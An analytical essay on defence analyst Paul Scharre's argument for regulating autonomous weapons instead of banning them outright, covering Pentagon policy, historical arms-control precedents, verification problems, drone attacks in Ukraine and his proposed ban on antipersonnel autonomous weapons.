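# Paul Scharre's case for regulating autonomous weapons instead of banning them all

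## What autonomous weapons are and why Scharre wants limits on them

Autonomous weapons are weapons that, once activated, search for, select and attack targets that no human has chosen individually. Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst, expects a ban on all of them to fail and argues that governments should regulate them instead. He proposes narrower limits, including a ban on antipersonnel autonomous weapons, which target people rather than vehicles, radars or other equipment.

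Armed forces want autonomous weapons mainly because an enemy can jam the radio link between a drone and its pilot, and because some attacks arrive faster than people can respond. Opponents object to machines deciding whom to kill. They include the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations that seeks a ban. States have discussed the matter in Geneva for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW).

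Scharre served as a US Army Ranger in Iraq and Afghanistan before moving to the Pentagon. He led the team there that wrote the US military's first policy on autonomous weapons, issued in 2012, according to 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that interviewed him for its podcast. Since 2014 he has worked on the subject at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, where he is now executive vice president. His book *Army of None* came out in 2018.

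### Degrees of autonomy

States have not agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Scharre sorts them by which decisions they leave to a person. In a 2018 talk at the Carnegie Council, an ethics institute in New York, he described three weapons that illustrate the differences.

The first is the HARM, a missile that American aircraft fire at enemy radars. The pilot launches it at a particular radar already known to be there, and an onboard sensor then detects the radar's signal and steers the missile towards it. The flight lasts about four and a half minutes. Nobody can call the missile back, but it can do little except hit or miss that radar. It is a semi-autonomous weapon, one that homes in on a target a human has chosen. Such weapons date back to a German torpedo of the Second World War that followed the noise of ships' propellers.

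The Israeli Harpy drone also destroys radars, but it can stay in the air for about two and a half hours and search over hundreds of kilometres. Whoever launches it does not need to know of a specific radar, only to suspect that the area contains some. Scharre calls the Harpy a fully autonomous weapon because nobody can intervene after launch. The HARM cannot be recalled either, but a person chooses its target before launch, whereas the Harpy finds its own and has more area and time in which to find a wrong one.

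Aegis, the combat system that defends US Navy ships against missiles and aircraft, has an automatic mode for attacks too fast or too numerous for the crew to handle. Once the crew switches it on, the system selects targets and fires while people watch and can stop it, which makes it a supervised autonomous weapon. The Phalanx gun on the same ships works similarly, firing at incoming objects whose speed, altitude and radar signature fit set criteria. Scharre wrote in *Army of None* (2018) that at least thirty countries have defensive weapons of this kind.

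Weapons like the Harpy have been much rarer. In the 1980s the US Navy had a version of the Tomahawk missile that flew a search pattern over the horizon to look for Soviet ships, but it withdrew the missile in the 1990s. Navy people explained to Scharre that a captain who did not know where the enemy was had little reason to fire an expensive missile to find out. That objection does not apply to drones that can fly home. In 2018 Scharre told an audience that the technology for a drone that hunts and kills unaided was "not there yet", but that has changed. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes an attack near Bakhmut, about two years before the paper's publication, in which ten Ukrainian drones used AI to identify targets and killed at least two combatants. These were probably the first such deaths.

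### What the Pentagon requires

Scharre helped to write the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, which defines an autonomous weapon as one that can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" (quoted in CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*). The current version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), keeps the 2012 original's main aim of making failures rarer and less harmful. Commanders and operators must exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. They must also follow the law of war, treaties, safety rules and the rules of engagement, as Garamone (2023) reported for the department in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*. Senior officials must generally approve new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, but some systems are exempt, such as supervised defences of ships and bases.

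The directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", as Michael Horowitz, the official who presented the 2023 revision, told Breaking Defense and other outlets. It also does not require a human in the loop, meaning a person who approves each attack. Scharre made this point to 80,000 Hours, although senior officers often talk as if the rule existed. In June 2026 a Pentagon official told NOTUS, in *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". The text supports Scharre's reading, because it defines weapons that can attack without further intervention and sets out how to get them approved, which plainly allows for their use.

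It is uncertain whether the directive will survive in this form. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the defence secretary 90 days, until early September, to issue an update and ordered yearly reviews after that. By late September the government had published no new version, according to Tan (2026) in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, a report for China's Xinhua news agency that drew on *The Washington Post*. The 2023 text was then still the latest public version.

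Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes a draft defence bill in Congress that would write the human judgment requirement and the review process into law. Liang also points out that the directive has never clearly defined "appropriate levels". To clarify the term, the bill would require, among other things, that operators be able to supervise a weapon and shut it off.

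### The girl on the mountain

Scharre's first reason for limits is moral, and it comes from his military service. In 2004 he was with a Ranger sniper team on a mountaintop near Afghanistan's border with Pakistan, watching for Taliban fighters crossing. At sunrise the team found its position badly exposed. A girl of five or six came out of the nearby village with a couple of goats and walked a long circle around the men. They heard the chirp of a radio and later realised she had been reporting on them. Taliban fighters arrived soon afterwards, and there was a gunfight.

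The men later discussed what to do if it happened again, such as detaining the person and searching for a radio. Nobody suggested shooting the girl, though Scharre says it would have been legal. The law of war requires soldiers to distinguish civilians from combatants, but it sets no minimum age for a combatant. It goes by conduct, and the girl was scouting for the enemy. Scharre told the Carnegie Council that a machine built to comply with the law "would have killed this little girl".

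A machine would not necessarily get such a case wrong. A programmer could forbid it to fire at small children, just as armies already give their soldiers rules of engagement stricter than the law. But the story shows that the written law leaves out some of what decent soldiers take for granted. Somebody would have to think of each omission beforehand and put it into code, which the Rangers did not need to do.

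How much this matters depends on the target. Scharre points out that the law of war does not explicitly require a human to make the targeting decision; it governs effects, such as harm to civilians. He argues that an autonomous vessel hunting submarines could meet that standard today, because a large metal object under the sea is not a school or a hospital. It might be a friendly submarine, which is a serious problem but a different one from harming civilians. In a crowded city, the same legal standard would be very hard to meet. The moral argument is therefore strongest against weapons that target people, the class he would ban.

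### Errors that repeat

The second reason, which follows from the risk of hitting one's own side, is that a single fault in an autonomous weapon can cause many mistakes. Scharre set this out at length in a 2016 CNAS report, *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*. People make mistakes in war constantly, but different people make different ones, and a soldier who fires at the wrong target may notice and stop. A weapon with a software fault will repeat the same mistake for as long as the conditions that trigger it last, and every other weapon running that software has the fault too. On this view, how much damage a system can do before a human steps in matters as well as how often it fails.

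Suppose a faulty weapon makes six wrong attacks a minute (an invented figure). The same fault leads to 6 wrong attacks if an operator stops the weapon after one minute, but 360 if nobody can stop it for an hour.

Ammunition limits how many mistaken attacks a weapon can make. A Harpy destroys itself in its first attack, so it can make only one. For drones of that type, the risk depends on how many a military has launched with the same fault.

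Scharre's main historical example is the Patriot, the US Army's air and missile defence system. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Scharre wrote in CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026) that humans were in the loop both times, but that automation was part of why they didn't understand what the system was doing. After the second incident, the military in effect took the Patriot out of use for the rest of the invasion.

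The case supports Scharre less directly than it first seems to. People were present during these failures, so the failures are evidence that a nominal human role is not enough, but they don't show what happens when there is no human at all. The ending does help his argument, because commanders could see that something was wrong and withdraw the system after two losses. They would not have had that choice with a large number of weapons already in the air and out of contact.

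Malicious software shows the same pattern on a larger scale. Stuxnet, the program that attacked Iranian centrifuges, had spread to computers in 150 countries by 2010, but its designers had built in safeguards that kept it from doing damage there. The Russian NotPetya worm of 2017 also spread beyond its intended targets, but it had no such safeguards and caused $10 billion in damage. Design made the difference between a nuisance and a disaster, which is a good reason to think that rules about design are worth having.

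In June 2026 Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, wrote to the Pentagon to ask how the revised directive would protect American troops from their own autonomous weapons. He warned that adversaries might manipulate systems the military had fielded in haste to cause friendly fire.

### War at machine speed

The third reason is that two weapons that each work correctly can still cause a disaster together. Scharre calls this a "flash war" and compares it to the stock market fall of 6 May 2010. Automated trading helped drive the Dow Jones index down by almost 1,000 points within minutes, before it recovered most of the loss. Trading firms do not show their algorithms to competitors, so nobody can test in advance how the programs will react to one another, and they react in milliseconds. Regulators responded with circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too far, but there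 is no one to impose a halt between armies at war.

China once seized an American underwater drone in the South China Sea, then returned it and blamed someone of low rank. Scharre asks what would have happened if robots on both sides had been instructed to shoot when grabbed. Human crews can follow vague orders, such as to defend themselves without starting a war, and they can doubt their instruments. In September 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov saw a warning of five incoming American missiles and reported a malfunction, partly because the warning system was new and partly because an attack with only five missiles made no sense. Scharre doubts that an automated system would have taken that context into account.

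At the Carnegie Council, Scharre himself called a flash war between physical weapons "probably not that plausible", because ships and aircraft move slowly enough for people to begin to react. He was more worried about cyberspace. In the later 80,000 Hours interview, he said machine-speed warfare along a whole front was several decades away. Escalation is therefore a weaker reason than accidents to restrict the drones and missiles of 2026.

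### Would machines make fewer mistakes?

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, thinks this reasoning compares machines with an idealised soldier. Real soldiers are tired, frightened and sometimes vengeful, and some commit war crimes. A robot has no life to protect, so it can hold its fire until the target is confirmed, and it can combine more sensor data than a person can. It could save civilians without being perfect, as long as it did better than the soldiers it replaced. Arkin presents this as a goal for research and has favoured a moratorium until machines can meet it.

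Scharre accepts much of Arkin's argument. He has compared it with the hope that self-driving cars will reduce road deaths, and in *Army of None* he wants militaries to use technology that makes war more precise and humane. But he argues that Arkin's gains come from adding automation, and that removing the human is a separate step. Software could warn an exhausted gunner that the building in the sights is a hospital, or that the man in the doorway is carrying a rake. The gunner could in turn overrule software that had mistaken the rake for a rifle, and removing the human would remove that check.

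Scharre's argument for combining human and machine is persuasive when a person has a working link and time to think, but some of his own examples lack one or the other. Russia has jammed American drones over Syria. A stealth drone looking for mobile missile launchers in North Korea might lose contact just as it found one, and a ship facing dozens of missiles has only seconds to respond. In those situations the choice is between an autonomous attack and no attack. His argument defeats the general case for removing people from the decision, but it leaves open what to do when the enemy has already cut them off.

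By March 2026, when the Pentagon was in open conflict with the AI company Anthropic over safeguards on military use of its models, Scharre was making a more practical case for limits. Militaries need rules, he wrote in the CNAS essay, "not because autonomy is inherently illegal or unethical" but because they will want their weapons to function as intended. Enemies can poison training data or plant false information for a system to find. As machines take over more tasks, people will be unable to check everything and will have to trust them. Scharre still wanted the Pentagon to adopt the technology faster, and he blamed delays on bureaucracy, procurement and military culture rather than ethical scruples. The Pentagon is moving quickly. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports plans for a new command for autonomous warfare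 to begin operating by October 2027.

Generals are likely to listen more to an appeal to self-interest than to an appeal to conscience. Self-interest is a strong argument for preventing accidents and escalation, but it doesn't address the case of the girl with the goats, because a machine that correctly identified her as a scout and shot her would have functioned as intended.

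## Why he expects a ban on all autonomous weapons to fail

Scharre developed his argument against a total ban while the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots was calling for one. Computer Weekly's *Amnesty International backs campaign to ban killer robots* reports that the coalition started in April 2013 as a pre-emptive effort to stop the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons. Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch, one of its founding organisations, said at the launch that such machines "should never be built", according to RTTNews' *Global Campaign To Stop "Killer Robots" Launched* (2013). Scharre uses "fully autonomous" to mean that no human can step in, whereas the Campaign uses it to mean that a weapon operates without meaningful human control. Many states also favour meaningful human control as a standard but have never agreed how to define it.

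The demand has since changed. In March 2019 the Campaign told states in Human Rights Watch's *Statement on Options for Future Work* (2019) that it still wanted a treaty to prohibit weapons that select and attack targets without meaningful human control. By November 2021 its guide for policymakers, *Stopping Killer Robots* (2021), asked for regulation as well as prohibitions. The Campaign now seeks a treaty that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict the use of the rest. Stop Killer Robots' *Our policies* sets out two prohibitions. One covers weapons that do not allow meaningful human control, such as those whose area or time of operation nobody can limit. The other covers every autonomous weapon that targets people, even under human control. Anyone using the remaining weapons would have to understand how they work and the situation in which they will be used.

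This brings the Campaign much closer to Scharre, who also wants to ban weapons that target people, though how close depends on what counts as meaningful control. A Harpy attacks only radars and runs out of fuel within hours, so a commander who knew the area well could probably use one under the Campaign's rules. The computer scientist Noel Sharkey has proposed a stricter test, under which a person must understand each attack, have time to deliberate and be able to call it off. Mary Ellen O'Connell, a law professor at Notre Dame, supports that test in *Banning Autonomous Weapons* (2023) and says it "amounts to a ban on autonomous systems". Scharre's objections therefore apply fully to O'Connell and others who still favour a total ban, but they apply to the Campaign only if it interprets meaningful control as strictly as Sharkey does.

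### Gas and bombs

In *Army of None*, Scharre examined why some weapons bans in history had held. In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) extended the survey, covering cases from ancient taboos on poison to cluster munitions. They conclude that armies at war refrain from using a weapon mainly because they fear the enemy will retaliate in kind. Whether an agreement is legally binding seems to have made little difference. A treaty still helps, because each side can see from it where the other expects it to stop.

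The ban on poison gas is the main success. Germany murdered people with gas on a vast scale in the Second World War but never used it against powers that could retaliate. Britain, France and the Soviet Union had declared that the 1925 Geneva Protocol against gas would no longer bind them if an enemy broke it. Bashar al-Assad gassed Syrians who had no means of retaliating. The rule was also very simple. The economist Thomas Schelling, whose work Scharre draws on, observed that allowing "some gas" would have led to arguments over how much and where, which "no gas" avoided.

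Cities had no such protection. States tried to set rules for bombing that allowed some targets and forbade others. Hitler at first held back from bombing British cities for fear of reprisals, but then German bombers hit central London at night by mistake. Britain responded in kind, and restraint soon collapsed. Night bombers were not accurate enough to hit only permitted targets, and people under the bombs could not tell an error from a change of policy.

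The historian Bret Devereaux disagrees with this account of gas. In ACOUP's *Why Don't We Use Chemical Weapons Anymore?* (2020), he argues that the leading armies gave it up largely because explosives worked better for most purposes. Scharre and Lamberth think gas kept some value, because even the threat of it makes enemy troops fight in masks, which restrict their breathing and spoil their aim. If Devereaux is right, the case of gas is a poor guide to whether armies will give up weapons they badly want, and a total ban on autonomous weapons is even less likely to succeed than Scharre thinks.

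Supporters of a ban put more faith in stigma, the shame that attaches to a weapon once most of the world has outlawed it. Goose, who had worked on the treaties against landmines and cluster munitions, called fully autonomous weapons "repugnant to the public conscience" at the Campaign's launch. In *The Need for a Preemptive Prohibition on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2014), he accepted that autonomy could bring military and even humanitarian advantages but held that full autonomy crosses a moral line. Scharre and Lamberth reply that fear of reprisal, not international disapproval, restrains armies in the heat of war. Yet they also say that the drafters of the landmine and cluster munition treaties chose complete prohibitions partly because these stigmatise weapons, and accept that a state's own sense of what is proper can hold it back.

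Recent events suggest that fear can outweigh the stigma attached to a weapon. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, all neighbours of Russia, decided to leave the landmine treaty, which Russia had never joined. Stigma had been enough to keep them in the treaty until they felt threatened.

Scharre draws three conditions for restraint from this history. States need a clear line, the weapon's horror has to outweigh its military usefulness, and rivals must be able to see enough of each other's behaviour to trust that the others are respecting the line. He doubts that a total ban on autonomous weapons would meet any of these conditions.

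### Where the line would go

The legal difference between the HARM and the Harpy would depend on whether the person who launched the weapon had a particular radar in mind. If engineers gave a HARM more fuel and a wider search area, it would eventually become a Harpy, but it is hard to say at what point. In *The trouble with trying to ban 'killer robots'* (2017), an article for the World Economic Forum, Scharre wrote that automation had crept into weapons for 70 years and that an apparently bright line could be "fuzzy up close". He noted that more than 3,000 AI and robotics researchers had proposed banning "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control" without defining those terms.

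A total ban would also cover the defensive systems that at least thirty countries already use. States will not leave their ships undefended against missiles, so the treaty would have to exempt these systems and would no longer be a total ban.

Treaty drafters have dealt with such problems before. The landmine and cluster munition treaties begin with "never under any circumstances" and, as Scharre and Lamberth point out, put the complications into the definitions. In *Stepping back from the brink* (2021), the political scientist Frank Sauer suggests instead that states take on a legal duty to keep meaningful human control over the use of force, which would reduce the need to sort weapons into lawful and unlawful types. He concedes that this requires new diplomatic language and that the military value of autonomy is hard to give up. He still considers regulation feasible, and necessary because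 the strategic and ethical risks outweigh the military benefits.

In the 2017 article, Scharre praised the focus on people as a starting point, because technology keeps changing and humans do not. But a requirement of human control is less clear than the rule "no gas", because two armies could use the same drone in the same way and disagree about whether anyone had controlled it.

Scharre and Lamberth also doubt that detailed definitions work for weapons that do not exist yet. In 1899 delegates at The Hague banned projectiles filled with gas but not canisters, and Germany used that loophole in the First World War. This objection is weaker than it was in 2022, because drones have now killed people autonomously in Ukraine and negotiators can describe real weapons. But the delay has also made a ban harder to agree on, because states find it easier to renounce a weapon before their forces depend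 on it.

### Horror against usefulness

Nuclear weapons are far more horrible than gas, but the states that have them keep them because they give a decisive advantage. States have, however, banned blinding lasers, and the International Committee of the Red Cross, in a 2026 paper on autonomous weapons, cites that ban as evidence that states can outlaw a weapon before its use spreads. Scharre and Lamberth agree that the ban has worked remarkably well, but they attribute part of its success to how little military advantage states give up by following it. It forbids lasers meant to blind permanently but allows "dazzlers", which blind temporarily and serve much the same purpose in battle.

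Scharre thinks armies would lose a great deal by giving up all autonomous weapons, especially where the enemy jams radio links. He also thinks many of these weapons do not shock the conscience. A drone that hunts radars attacks equipment, and anyone it hurts suffers the same wounds an ordinary missile would cause. Many older bans covered weapons that caused cruel or unfamiliar injuries.

Opinion polls suggest broader unease. Stop Killer Robots cites Ipsos surveys from 2019 and 2020 in which more than three in five people opposed developing weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. That wording includes weapons that hunt radars, though many respondents probably imagined machines hunting people. But Scharre and Lamberth quote the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, who calls public opinion "far from decisive" for weapons bans.

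The AI researcher Stuart Russell thinks both sides have focused too much on whether these weapons hit the right targets. He worries about scale. In *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2022), he describes a quadcopter smaller than a tin of shoe polish, carrying three grams of explosive, enough to kill a person at close range. A shipping container could hold a million of them. Because nobody has to supervise each one, a very small group could launch them all, with software that picked out men of a certain age or members of an ethnic group.

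Russell appeals to the self-interest of governments, and his argument has a precedent. In 1966 American scientists warned President Johnson that biological weapons, once perfected, would become a cheap means of mass extermination. His successor, Richard Nixon, came to believe that such weapons would make the United States less secure and renounced them in 1969.

The argument is persuasive for small weapons that kill people. It has little bearing on submarine hunters or the Harpy, and Russell has considered a narrower ban himself. In late 2019 he met people on both sides of the debate at the Boston home of the physicist Max Tegmark, where they discussed setting a minimum weight and explosive charge for autonomous weapons. Their model was the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which banned exploding projectiles under 400 grams and still roughly holds. Such a rule would let the major powers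 keep autonomous submarines, tanks and aircraft.

Russell called a size limit better than nothing but still preferred a total ban. He argued that under a limit the world would come to accept that machines may decide whom to kill, manufacturers would keep pushing for smaller weapons, and a black market would probably emerge. The first objection does not apply to Scharre's proposal, which would ban autonomous weapons that target people, whatever their size, and so would not require accepting that machines may decide whom to kill.

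In *Army of None* (2018), Scharre wrote that the main reason for building fully autonomous weapons "seems to be the assumption that others might do ...". This supports a total ban, because a ban that everyone obeyed would remove that reason. The war in Ukraine has since given armies another reason, because a drone that can finish its attack after losing its radio link is useful whether or not the enemy has such drones.

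### The software patch

States can often check on each other without inspectors. Satellites can photograph missile silos, and battleships were too big to build unnoticed. The 1899 ban on expanding bullets and the 1925 gas protocol have no formal verification system. According to Scharre and Lamberth, states need some way to find out whether a rival is complying, but it doesn't have to be a formal one.

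Inspectors may be unable to see whether a weapon is autonomous. In *Army of None*, Scharre warns that the only difference between a weapon with a human in the loop and one without could be a software patch. Consider a drone that finds a target by itself, then requests its operator's permission to attack. It already has the camera, explosive and recognition software, so a programmer only has to delete the request. An inspector who examined the drone in the morning would not know what software it was running by the afternoon. A government could keep the patch in reserve and install it on every drone when war broke out, and its rivals would have to assume that it might. Even after an attack, investigators might not be able to tell from the wreckage whether anyone had approved it.

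If violations are hard to detect, the fear of retaliation that Scharre relies on to make bans work is weaker. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) explains that states generally depend on reciprocity because no outside authority can force them to comply with arms control. A state can't easily respond in kind to a violation it doesn't know about. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) supports such agreements but concedes that they may do little for security without credible verification. It compares the problem to biological weapons, for which states have failed to set up formal verification despite decades of talks.

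A treaty could require armies to keep sealed records of who approved each attack. Inspectors would then need access to the systems that find and select targets, and few armies would show those systems to a likely enemy.

Russell's concern with mass production suggests that a treaty would not have to catch every altered drone if it stopped companies from making and selling autonomous ones by the million, because factories on that scale are hard to hide. This approach is weaker because autonomous drones don't always need special hardware. Ukraine and Russia already build millions of small drones for human pilots, and a software update could make many of the more capable ones autonomous without any new production.

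### Who would obey

Scharre argues that a ban would disarm only the countries that obey it. Jamming could make such a country's drones useless while an enemy's autonomous drones kept attacking. Scharre and Lamberth also quote Crootof's related point that a ban can hardly count as a success if most of the world ratifies it but the states that make or use the weapon do not. According to Russell, the United States and Russia were the main opponents of a ban in 2022, with some support from Britain, Israel and Australia.

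O'Connell rejects the idea that law should give way because the weapons are coming anyway. In her view, the limits on killing rest on natural law, moral principles that hold whatever technology makes possible and however states behave. She adds that attempts to reinterpret the rules create confusion about what they require, which makes violations more likely, and she sees Russia's war against Ukraine as a result of weakened norms. Her argument works well against the claim that a norm lapses when states break it, but poorly against Scharre, who asks what happens to those who obey. Russia invaded Ukraine even though the prohibition on invading other countries is among the clearest in international law.

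Shortly before a CCW conference in November 2026, Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) warned that failure to act would leave civilians "dangerously exposed" to advancing military technology. The warning is a reason to reach some agreement, but it does not favour a total ban over narrower limits.

A better reply comes from Scharre's own work with Lamberth, which says that few agreements are free of violations and that even a partly successful one can reduce harm. By that standard, a ban could be worthwhile even if Russia didn't join. But some countries would give up far more than others by joining, since Costa Rica would lose almost nothing while Estonia might give up weapons it needed to survive.

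### Complete bans have lasted longer

Some of the history Scharre cites also counts against regulation. He and Lamberth find that complete bans have usually done better than rules about how militaries may use a weapon. States banned exploding bullets and blinding lasers outright, and those bans have largely held. States only restricted which targets submarines and bombers could attack, and then attacked forbidden targets in wartime. Scharre and Lamberth even suggest that arms control for aircraft and submarines might have succeeded if states had banned both entirely.

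This is a difficulty for anyone who wants to permit autonomous weapons under conditions. A rule that allows them at sea but not in cities, or only with enough human judgment, resembles the rules that broke down in both world wars. The Campaign's two-part treaty is less simple than its original demand, and simple rules seem to have worked better in the past. Complicated agreements between Washington and Moscow did work for a time, but they involved only two parties and mostly limited what each could build or deploy in peacetime.

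The comparison may be weaker evidence than it seems, because states choose which weapons to ban completely and tend to pick those they can do without. Britain proposed abolishing submarines at the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, but France refused, and negotiators settled for rules on their use. Complete bans may have lasted partly because they were simple and partly because armies did not much want the weapons, and how much each mattered cannot be told from the historical cases. If lack of demand was the main reason, a simpler treaty would not keep a ban on radar-hunting drones from failing.

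The ban on blinding lasers had two advantages. It outlawed a whole class of weapon, and the class was a narrow one that armies could do without. Scharre proposes the same kind of ban for antipersonnel autonomous weapons. It is less certain that armies can do without these, because the Ukrainian drones near Bakhmut were hunting soldiers.

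## The limits he proposes instead

In *Army of None*, Scharre weighed four ways to limit autonomous weapons. One was a ban on fully autonomous weapons, which he tried to make workable by exempting fixed defences and single-use weapons such as the Harpy. The ban would then cover robotic vehicles that patrol and return, which he found most troubling. He still expected it to collapse in wartime, because armies could "flip the switch" to full autonomy. The other options were a ban on antipersonnel autonomous weapons, a code of conduct for encounters between robotic vehicles, and a general principle about the human role in killing.

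Six years later, in the *Foreign Affairs* article *The Perilous Coming Age of AI Warfare*, Scharre (2024) dropped the ban on fully autonomous weapons and recommended five measures. He kept the ban on weapons that target people, turned the general principle into a human judgment rule, and turned the code of conduct into rules to prevent incidents between drones. He added shared practices for testing and an agreement to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. Governments could adopt each measure separately, in whatever forum suited them.

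### A ban on weapons that target people

Scharre thinks a ban on antipersonnel autonomous weapons is more likely than a total ban to meet his conditions for restraint. The line is easier to draw because, as he wrote in 2018, no army used an antipersonnel equivalent of a homing missile or an automatic air defence, so negotiators would not have to make exceptions. He paraphrased John Canning, a US Navy engineer, as saying "let machines target machines; let people target people." The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) also wants this ban and argued for it again in *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026).

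Weapons that target people are also more dangerous when they go wrong. If an autonomous weapon attacks the wrong tank, the crew can climb out and run, but "a person can't stop being human". Many fighters do not wear uniforms, so the software would have to tell whether a man with a rifle is a combatant or a farmer guarding his land. It would also have to distinguish a soldier who was surrendering from one who was pretending to. Tank crews can surrender by leaving their vehicle, and a weapon built to attack only vehicles would not follow them.

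Ramos, who led a Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, draws on that experience to make a similar distinction in *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026). Ramos thinks autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean but not in close combat on the ground, where a child crouching by the road might be playing, injured or planting a bomb. In 2009 Ramos authorised the platoon to fire after radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team had all pointed to the same conclusion. They fired at the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded. A person with good information can therefore make the same mistake Ramos fears from a machine, and Ramos accepts that software might have caught the error. But a person was accountable for this one, and Ramos told the commander at once whose decision it had been.

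Scharre's remaining reason, that armies would lose little by giving these weapons up, has held up least well. In 2018 he argued that armies take humans out of the decision when they lack either time or a radio link, and that neither problem usually arises with human targets. Massed infantry charges had not worked since the invention of the machine gun, so a sentry gun like South Korea's would gain perhaps half a second by firing without permission. Early in a war, when both sides were jamming each other, they would be attacking radars, missile launchers and ships rather than people. To kill a particular terrorist leader, they could use a semi-autonomous weapon against a target chosen by a human.

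In the 2024 article, Scharre described how armies in Ukraine jam each other's drones along the front, locate drone pilots to attack them, and use small drones to hunt soldiers. He called autonomous drones "so valuable" because they need no radio link, yet he also wrote that the harm from antipersonnel autonomous weapons "far exceeds their military value". Both statements can be true, but since the military value is no longer small, the case for a ban then depends on the harm being very great.

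The Ukrainian attack near Bakhmut, which killed at least two soldiers, was an early attempt to exploit that value. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places it near the town of Chasiv Yar around mid-2024. The ten quadcopters cut their radio links before they searched for targets, and no human took part in the final decision. According to Small Wars Journal, they had instructions to destroy everything they encountered. Castellanos-Jankiewicz quotes their maker, Alexander Kokhanovskyy: "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead." The account comes from Kokhanovskyy, and the Ukrainian government has not confirmed it. Ukraine's rules forbid full autonomy in the final stage of an attack, but Kokhanovskyy wants them changed.

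A single test does not prove that armies need such weapons, and there are alternatives. Many drones in Ukraine use AI only for the "last mile", steering themselves to a target that a pilot has picked. Others trail a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming does not affect. Scharre's ban would allow both because a human still chooses whom to attack. The ban would deny armies a way to attack soldiers whom no pilot can see, and it would keep pilots within the enemy's reach. These are real losses, but much smaller than giving up guided drones altogether.

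The weapons' higher value also makes cheating more serious. Scharre admitted in *Army of None* that a software patch would be as hard to detect under this ban as under a total one, and that terrorists could build their own weapons. He hoped that states would tolerate small violations because the weapons were of little use. An army losing soldiers to illegal drones would be less tolerant. The countries that left the landmine treaty in 2025 also abandoned a ban on an antipersonnel weapon, and did so before any enemy had attacked them.

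### What happened in Zaporizhzhia

The best-documented case of an AI-guided drone killing civilians would have fallen outside the ban because the drone's target was equipment. On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone flew towards a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. It missed its target, hit a wall and exploded, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two other people. Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, reported that its operators had programmed it to fly to the station and then find its exact target, most likely propane tanks.

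Ukrainian officials and outside experts describe the drone as fully autonomous, but it is a borderline case because its operators chose the petrol station and its software chose what to hit there. The Harpy has far more autonomy. Ukrainian officials also regard the station as a civilian object, and if they are right, the law of war already forbade the attack.

Investigators can sometimes verify from the wreckage after an attack whether a weapon was autonomous and whether it targeted people. This drone had no antennas, which led air defence commanders to suspect that no pilot was guiding it. It carried an Nvidia minicomputer, a commercial product costing a few hundred dollars, and because nobody had encrypted it, investigators could read what kinds of target the software looked for. An army trying to hide a violation would presumably encrypt the computer and might fit an antenna for show.

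Three days after Kramer's report appeared, Scharre went on CNN to discuss the dangers of leaving targeting to machines and how governments could prevent the worst outcomes, according to CNAS's *UN, Red Cross Call for Rules on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2026).

### The human judgment rule

Scharre's first measure in 2024 would cover every autonomous weapon, including those that target equipment. In CNAS's *Human judgment and lethal decision-making in war* (2018), he had asked which decisions people should keep even if machines became able to make them. He starts from the principle, also found in the Pentagon's law of war manual, that the law binds people, not weapons. A person must therefore decide whether an attack is lawful and cannot hand that duty to a machine.

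The rule has three parts:

- A human judges that the attack is lawful.
- That person has specific information about the target, the weapon, the surroundings and the context.
- The weapon operates within limits on area, time, possible targets and means of attack.

The ICRC (2022) proposes similar limits for weapons that do not target people. Scharre would accept either a binding rule or a political declaration.

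In an invented example of the rule, a commander wants to destroy an air defence radar. Photographs from an hour ago show it on a bare hill with no houses nearby. The commander sends a radar-hunting drone to circle the hill for 30 minutes, staying within two kilometres of the radar and attacking only that type of radar. The commander knows roughly what the drone will hit and who might be hurt, and can weigh one against the other. That judgment holds only inside the circle, an area of about 13 square kilometres, and only for the half hour. It would become invalid sooner if a column of refugees stopped on the hill. If the drone has no radio link, the commander cannot call it back when that happens, so the time limit has to be short.

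Suppose the commander instead gives an identical drone three days to roam a province of 20,000 square kilometres. The commander knows that the province contains radars of this type, but not where they are or what is next to them. On the second day, the enemy could park one beside a hospital. On the third, friendly troops could capture another, or the two sides could agree a ceasefire. The commander can judge that such radars are lawful targets in general, but even at launch doesn't know enough to judge whether most of the particular attacks the drone might make would be lawful.

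Because the two drones are identical, no one using this approach has to decide how much fuel separates a HARM from a Harpy. But it doesn't settle the cases in between. A real Harpy is one of them, and honest lawyers could disagree about whether its commander knew enough. Scharre accepts that states could not use his principle to determine which weapons they may have. He compares it to the ban on excessive civilian harm, which is also open to interpretation but still useful.

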